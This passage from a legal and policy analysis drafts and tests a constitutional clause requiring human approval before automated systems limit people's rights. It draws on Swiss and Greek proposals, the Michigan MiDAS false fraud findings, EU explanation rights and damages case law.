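The clause is hard to enforce because it is so general. It places the duty on AI, which nobody can sue, and it names two aims that can conflict. If the woman had lost her allowance in Greece, she could argue that the software had reduced her freedom. The government could reply that cheaper administration makes society more prosperous, and the court would have no basis in the clause for preferring either argument. Swiss politicians raised a similar objection when the federal parliament considered a right to digital integrity. According to the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel, most members of the responsible committee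 thought it bad practice to create fundamental rights with only symbolic effect.

The usual reply is that constitutions state principles and statutes fill in the details. New Democracy's *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, the explanatory report on the proposals, describes a constitution as abstract by definition and suggests removing overly detailed wording from several other articles. General wording can have strong effects. The German ruling on police data analysis and the South African ruling on automated bank checks both rested on broadly worded rights.

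Unlike those guarantees, the Greek clause does not give a person a claim against the state. It also does not require parliament to pass a statute, so a court could hardly object if parliament never filled in the details. A court could still use the clause to interpret an unclear statute, for example by preferring a reading that keeps an official involved.

### Choosing the words

A clause that protects the woman has to be more specific. The example clause developed below is the author's illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

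The drafter has to choose between a right, a duty and a ban. A right that people must invoke does not help those who never learn that software was involved. A duty to supervise the system might still leave the woman without a human decision in her case. The specimen clause is therefore a ban that the person affected can enforce.

The clause begins, "No public authority, and nobody acting for one, may let an automated system". This binds the authority, which can appear in court, rather than the AI. The words "nobody acting for one" cover contractors such as Australia's employment services providers. Zurich and Neuchâtel could bind only the state, because relations between private parties are a federal matter in Switzerland. A national constitution could also bind companies, but a statute can more easily distinguish between a bank that closes someone's only account and a shop that refuses a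 refund.

The term "automated system" should remain usable when the technology changes. Zurich's counter-proposal referred to an "algorithm", a word that also describes a paper checklist. Neuchâtel's committee described AI as an algorithm that can learn, which would exclude the Australian cancellation software because it followed fixed rules. The woman has lost her allowance without a human decision whether or not the software can learn.

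The next words are "take or in substance determine an action". Zurich's counter-proposal covered only "decisions", so an authority could argue that freezing an account is a technical step rather than a decision. The EU's Court of Justice had to interpret "decision" broadly to include a credit score. "In substance determine" covers cases where a clerk signs whatever the software recommends.

To fall under the clause, an action must be "of a kind that can seriously limit a constitutional right". Officials can recognise such actions in advance. The word "seriously" excludes traffic lights.

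The ban applies "unless a human being has first approved that action". Without "first", an authority could rely on a supervisor who watches the system or on a review months later. Because the clause says "that action", an official's finding on one part of the case, such as an excuse, does not count as approval of the cancellation. The clause says "human being" rather than "person" because lawyers also call companies "persons", and a future legislature might give some AI systems legal personality.

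The remaining sentences state what the approver needs, put the burden of proof on the authority and limit what parliament may change. Parliament can still decide how many reviewers an agency must employ and how often it must test them, but it cannot declare that a one-click approval is enough. The specimen has no exceptions yet, since the test cases should show which ones it needs. In full, it has 83 words:

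> No public authority, or anyone acting for one, may let an automated system take or in substance determine an action of a kind that can seriously limit a constitutional right unless a human being has first approved it. The approver must have the authority, information, competence and time to refuse, and must answer for the result. Anyone affected may go to court, where the authority must prove that it met these conditions. Statutes may add to these conditions but not weaken them.

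Under this clause, the court could annul the decision to stop the woman's allowance without asking whether the software was right about her income.

### A tax notice

Suppose a tax office's software prepares a notice for the woman in the earlier example, who owes 6,000. Since that is a serious sum for her, an official would have to approve the notice before it is sent. If the country sends 3 million such notices a year and each approval takes 2 minutes, officials would spend 100,000 hours a year on them. That is full-time work for about 70 reviewers, each working 120 hours a month and mostly confirming correct sums.

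The clause is too strict here and needs the exemption for fixed rules and undisputed facts. The notice can list the facts and give her a month to object. If she then mentions her brother's gift, an official has to decide the disputed part of the tax.

If she had claimed a refund and the software had refused it, the tax office might argue that a refusal is not an action, so the clause should also state that it is.

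### An arrest warrant

A man misses a court hearing because the summons went to his old address. The court's software detects his absence and issues an arrest warrant, which appears on police officers' phones. The original clause forbids this because no human approved the warrant.

The new exemption for tax notices could undo this protection. Parliament might pass a statute requiring the arrest of anyone who misses a hearing. The exemption could then cover the arrest of a man whose summons never arrived, because applying the statute requires no judgement and he has not disputed facts he does not know about. The exemption should therefore apply only if the person received the facts. The police might still arrest him before he can prove that the summons never arrived, so the clause should also rule out any exemption for arrest and detention.

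The specimen also refers only to "a human being", while many constitutions require a judge to issue an arrest warrant. A government could argue that the newer clause replaces the older requirement and that a police clerk may now approve warrants. Adding a sentence that preserves all other constitutional safeguards can prevent this.

### An emergency shutdown

On a freezing night, sensors in a city's gas network detect a large leak. Gas could reach a cellar and explode within three minutes, but the engineer on duty needs eight to check the readings. The software could close a valve within seconds. That would leave 400 homes without heating, which could endanger residents who are old or ill, so the original clause requires the engineer's approval, even though the gas could explode before he finishes checking.

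An exception for emergencies is necessary, but governments are quick to declare emergencies. The exception should therefore depend on the danger of waiting for an official to decide, not on how dangerous the situation is. Suppose a government claims that a protest endangers lives and lets software shut down the mobile network. It would have to prove that a delay of a few minutes for an official's decision would have put someone in immediate danger, and it could seldom do so.

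People should also set the system's limits beforehand. The network's engineers could decide, for example, that the software may close valves to homes but not the one that supplies a hospital. After the software acts, a person must immediately review the shutdown and be able to end it. The exception must not allow software to shoot people or lock them up, since supporters of an armed police robot would also say that people will die if it waits.

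With these changes, the clause has 176 words:

> 1. No public authority, and nobody acting for one, may let an automated system take or in substance determine an action of a kind that can seriously limit a constitutional right unless a human has first approved that action. A refusal counts as an action.
> 2. The approver must have the authority, information, competence and time to refuse, and must answer for the result.
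> 3. A statute may exempt an action that requires no judgement if the person affected received the facts, had time to dispute them and did not. It may not exempt an arrest or detention, or weaken this article in any other way.
> 4. If waiting for approval would put a life in immediate danger, a system may act first, within limits a human has set, but may not detain anyone or use force against them. A human must review the action at once and be able to end it.
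> 5. Anyone affected may go to court, where the authority must prove that it complied with this article. Other constitutional safeguards continue to apply.

The clause is now more than twice as long, and people who want constitutions to be abstract will dislike it. A drafter could shorten it by leaving the exceptions to statute, but then parliament could decide that almost everything is an exception.

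The clause is also strict about suspected fraud. It probably lets a benefits agency's software hold a suspicious transfer for an hour, because a short delay is seldom serious. But a person must approve before the software freezes the whole account, even though some thieves will act before the reviewer does.

### The case for an ordinary statute

Zurich's government opposed both texts partly because it thought existing fundamental rights already gave enough protection. It also argued that a revised data protection act, then before parliament, met the initiative's concerns best (record of Kantonsrat Zürich). Parliament finished its detailed debate on that act shortly before the vote, according to *Bericht aus dem Kantonsrat* (Wibmer, 2025), an account by a member of the cantonal parliament.

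The claim about existing rights is doubtful for human control. Courts have derived much from the rights to fair procedure and privacy, but seldom a duty to have a person approve a routine decision. The argument for a statute is more convincing, because a legislature can correct a statute quickly. The specimen clause needed changes after each of the three cases, and a fourth would probably expose another mistake. If Greece adopted the clause and then found that mistake, correcting it would again take two parliaments with an election between them, and the constitution forbids a new revision within five years of the last one.

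A statute can also cover companies more precisely and make it possible to estimate what human control will cost. The government in Zurich expected considerable extra costs from limiting automation but could not estimate them because nobody had decided on the details. A new constitutional right also needs enforcement. Neuchâtel's data protection commissioner told the committee that better enforcement of existing rules could also improve protection, and complained that he had the equivalent of 1.8 full-time posts to monitor all data processing by the canton and its municipalities.

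However, the legislature that passes a statute can also weaken it, and governments have a strong motive to do so. Human control costs money every month, and most of the people it protects never learn that it helped them. Britain allowed most solely automated decisions through an ordinary Act, and the European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. A benefits agency that needs 50 reviewers and has 5 will ask for a similar change, and a parliament short of money may agree.

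Putting the clause in a constitution rather than a statute adds more in some countries than in others. In Neuchâtel, a simple majority of parliament can propose an amendment after two debates, and voters then decide, so an amendment is not much harder to pass than a controversial statute. In Greece or Germany, amending the constitution is much harder than passing a statute. A clause in the Swiss federal constitution could guide lawmakers but would seldom be grounds for overruling them in court, because Swiss courts cannot set federal statutes aside.

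Where courts can set statutes aside, it is probably best to split the rules between the constitution and a statute. The constitution should contain the ban, the requirements for the approver and the outer limits of any exception, because a government would be most tempted to weaken these. The list of covered actions, the number of reviewers, the tests they must pass and the rules for companies belong in the statute, where parliament can adjust them every year.

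A country that lacks the majority for a constitutional amendment could first pass the specimen clause as a statute. The statute would protect the woman from her housing authority immediately, though the next parliament could repeal it. A few years of court cases would show which words need to change before the clause becomes hard to repeal.

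## Enforcing the rule and repairing breaches

An authority that breaches the rule on human control will rarely admit it. When a claimant's payment stops, the letter informing her may carry the name of an official who never opened her file. Before she can challenge the decision, she has to find out that software was involved and how it reached its result.

### Learning what the machine did

An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company claimed the details were a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the information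 she had received suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the software used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and the company may not use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

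A benefits agency could write, "We stopped your payment because our software counted a deposit of 900 as wages. If it had counted the money as a loan, your payment would have continued." The claimant would then know to send the loan agreement.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A procedure like this could have helped the Houston teachers check their scores.

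But the right covers only solely automated decisions, so an authority can avoid it by claiming that an official decided. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside it. The SCHUFA ruling brings some of them back in. A constitutional rule should require an explanation whenever software contributed to a covered action, even if the authority believes a human had control. The explanation should come with the notice, because getting one through the courts can take years. The Austrian woman won her first ruling more than five years before the EU court's judgment, and her case then had to go back to Vienna.

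### Proving that control was real

Suppose the claimant knows that software recommended stopping her payment, and the agency replies that an official approved the decision. Like the Uber drivers, she has no access to the records, so she would nearly always lose if she had to prove that the approval was a formality. If the official did exercise meaningful control, the agency can prove it fairly easily, because the test for such control already requires a record of who decided and why.

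The most practical objection is the number of cases. If 2% of the 60,000 people affected each month went to court and each case took the agency 3 hours, it would spend 3,600 hours a month on them, the working time of 30 of its 50 reviewers. Sending the record with the notice would probably discourage some hopeless claims, and a tribunal could decide many others without a hearing, but the remaining work could still be considerable.

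The burden of proof may also lead agencies to produce paperwork for its own sake. An agency that expects lawsuits can have its reviewers tick a box confirming that they considered all the evidence. Courts should give more weight to records that reviewers do not write themselves, such as logs of the documents they opened, and to tests that plant files with wrongful decisions to see whether reviewers catch them. Poor test results make the agency's account harder to believe, although good results do not prove that anyone read a particular claimant's letter.

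An authority may also lose a case just because a record is missing, even though its decision was right. That is tolerable if the court only orders a new decision by a human, but less so if it awards damages. A claimant seeking damages should have to prove her loss, and the authority should not have to pay if it proves that a reviewer with real control would have approved the same action.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

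Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect benefit fraud and, in most cases, to make the official finding. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records of a data-import fault in the $47 million system, so it often accused people based on incomplete information.

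The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to two of them. Grant Bauserman had received benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time through its website, but in June 2015, before it had resolved his protest, the agency took his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" because he had been entitled to the benefits.

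Teddy Broe said he missed the accusation because the agency sent it to an online account he no longer used. The agency also took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, but later decided in his favour. Even people who saw the messages might not have understood them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

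MiDAS became known for being wrong 93% of the time. This figure comes from a partial review in 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the total number of fraud cases at 53,633. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the agency had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. Its final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

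| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 44,100 fraud findings, or 70%. Most of the people in these cases had received money they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to cheat. The agency had therefore wrongly accused them of fraud, though some may still have owed a repayment.

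The lower rate in the second row doesn't prove that investigators prevented mistakes, since the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them. About 9,900 findings were wrong even though an investigator was involved, and a rule that accepted any human involvement would have left them in place.

### Annulling, suspending and restoring

A court can annul an action that no human approved, but the authority can have an official approve the same action the next day. An annulment does not necessarily get anyone paid, as the order in the humanities grants case shows. In benefits cases, the court should also order the authority to pay until a human has validly decided to stop the payments. Otherwise the authority would save money every month it operated without reviewers.

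Annulling one decision also leaves the system running. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered Michigan to stop collecting money from anyone whose fraud finding dated from the MiDAS period, unless staff reviewed the case individually and sent a new notice. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had agreed to the order, and that the governor had signed a law that week prohibiting unemployment fraud findings made without a human. The order is a good model because it stopped the harmful step without interrupting benefits. However, it came 17 months after the agency had stopped making automated findings. A government can also delay such an order by appealing, as South Africa's did over its automated grant checks.

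The state settled the federal case soon afterwards. It agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection while an appeal was pending, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. It had reviewed people's cases without waiting for them to ask, which was essential because appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7%. But a refund does not compensate someone for an eviction or for the interest on a loan she took out in the meantime.

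### Damages under the state constitution

Bauserman sought damages for a breach of the Michigan constitution's due process guarantee, which does not mention damages. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that he could claim them. Justice Megan Cavanagh reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right, and that courts are responsible for enforcing the constitution. People can therefore claim damages from the state unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch has provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well as damages would. The state is liable for what its agents do even if they were not following an official policy.

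Justice David Viviano dissented because he thought courts could order the government to stop violating the constitution, but only the legislature could create claims for compensation. He also objected that a legislature could not know which remedy the judges would consider adequate. This is a problem for a state that wants to design its own compensation scheme. Justice Elizabeth Welch, who was in the majority, tried to reduce it by stressing that an adequate remedy need not be ideal.

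At this stage the judges had to accept Bauserman's allegations as true, so they never found that the agency had violated the constitution. Three months later, the state announced a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022). A court gave final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after Bauserman lost his tax refund.

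Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people were to share the $20 million settlement, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost. But the agency itself estimated that computer errors had led to about 40,000 false accusations. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves.

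The lawsuit was about missing notices and hearings, so it did not resolve whether software may decide that someone committed fraud. Under a rule requiring human control, all 40,195 findings the computer made alone would have been breaches, because deciding whether someone intended to cheat requires judgement. For the other 22,589, the agency would have had to prove that its investigators had real control.

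### The limits on federal damages

People have a much weaker claim to damages when a US federal agency violates their constitutional rights. In *Bivens* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed a claim against individual federal agents, but it has recognised such claims only twice since. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that in *Egbert v. Boule*, decided shortly before *Bauserman*, the Court all but ruled out new ones unless Congress authorises them. Like Viviano, the Court reasoned that creating such a remedy is a matter for the legislature.

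A federal statute allows damages claims against state and local officials who violate the federal constitution, but not against the states themselves. If a federal agency's software wrongly stopped a pension, the pensioner could probably recover the missed payments but hardly any damages for the constitutional violation.

State courts are also divided over damages under their own constitutions, so a drafter should not leave the question to judges. The specimen clause lets anyone affected go to court but does not mention remedies. It should add, "The court may annul the action, suspend the system and order the authority to pay compensation."

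### Who should answer for a breach

When something goes wrong, the easiest person to blame is the reviewer who clicked "approve". She then becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and the blame she takes protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea partly from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

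Montgomery describes such a reviewer as close enough to the decision to be blamed but too constrained to prevent it. The log records her approval but not whether she had a practical alternative. Requiring human control could make this worse by ensuring that a named person is always on record.

To avoid that, the person affected should sue the authority rather than the reviewer. The legal test for control also helps, because if the reviewer had 36 seconds and no access to the claimant's letter, the law treats the software as having acted, and the managers who set her workload have to explain themselves. The record should therefore include how many files she had that day and whether she needed anyone's consent to refuse. The authority must not punish her for reporting that she cannot review the cases properly.

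She should still answer for her own conduct. If she had six minutes and did not open the letter, her employer can discipline her. But making her pay damages for an honest mistake would encourage her to choose the answer least likely to get her sued, which may not be the right one.

The supplier should be responsible for defects in its software, but the claimant should not have to work out whether the software or the agency's data caused the mistake. The agency can compensate her first and then recover the money from the supplier if the software caused the mistake.

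The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. The directive was meant to make it easier to prove claims about harm from AI, so it might have helped claimants in the EU who want to sue a supplier directly. According to Wilson and colleagues, critics thought that it protected commercial secrets and still left claimants with a huge problem in proving causation. It also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to add one in name only.

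Bauer notes that no successor is planned and that the main remaining instrument is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. The directive provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It covers harm such as injury and property damage, but not a lost benefit or discrimination by itself. Claimants must rely on other law for those, such as national rules on state liability or the GDPR's right to compensation.

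### Penalties above the loss

Compensation may not deter breaches if few people can prove them. If an agency wrongly takes 100 from each of 50 people and only 10 of them win in court, it pays 1,000 for 5,000 of harm. A penalty above the loss could make up the difference.

Bauer models how large such a penalty can be in a private contract. A company promises its client competent human oversight of AI and agrees to pay if the oversight fails. The client cannot see how good the overseers are, but a company with poor ones would be reluctant to promise a large payment. On average, the payment fully compensates the client only if it is at least the loss divided by the probability of proving the failure.

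Suppose a failure costs the client 10,000 and she could normally prove it 85% of the time. The overseers rely on the same AI model as the system they check, so they share some of its mistakes. This reduces her chance of proof by a fifth, to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The company must promise at least 10,000 ÷ 0.68, or about 14,700, which is 1.47 times the loss.

A court may refuse to enforce that much. American contract law ties agreed damages to the anticipated or actual loss. If a court enforced only 10,000, the promise would be worth 6,800 on average. English courts can enforce more if the payment protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes they would treat competent oversight as a legitimate interest only if people expect courts to enforce payments large enough to distinguish good companies from bad ones.

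The ceiling therefore depends on what people expect it to be. If everyone expects courts to enforce only the loss, the promises do not set anyone apart, so courts see no interest to protect and enforce only the loss. In Bauer's English example, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. Expectations above that point rise towards a ceiling of four times the loss, and those below it fall back to the loss itself. The ceiling also depends on a company's ability to pay. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, the ceiling can collapse and stay low even after they return.

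The model assumes that companies always write the largest penalty courts might enforce, and that courts recognise the protected interest completely or not at all. Bauer based the numbers on legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data. The ceiling of four, for instance, comes from a case about default interest. He knows of no court that has recognised competent oversight as a protected interest. He also discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

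A benefits agency could apply the basic arithmetic to its contracts with suppliers, where contract law allows it. The legislature can set the penalty for the agency's own breaches by statute, so the contractual ceiling does not apply to them. A fine paid to the treasury would only move public money and might leave the agency with less to spend on reviewers. It would be better to pay the penalty to the people whose rights the agency breached, and to bar the agency from stopping any more benefit payments until it has enough reviewers.
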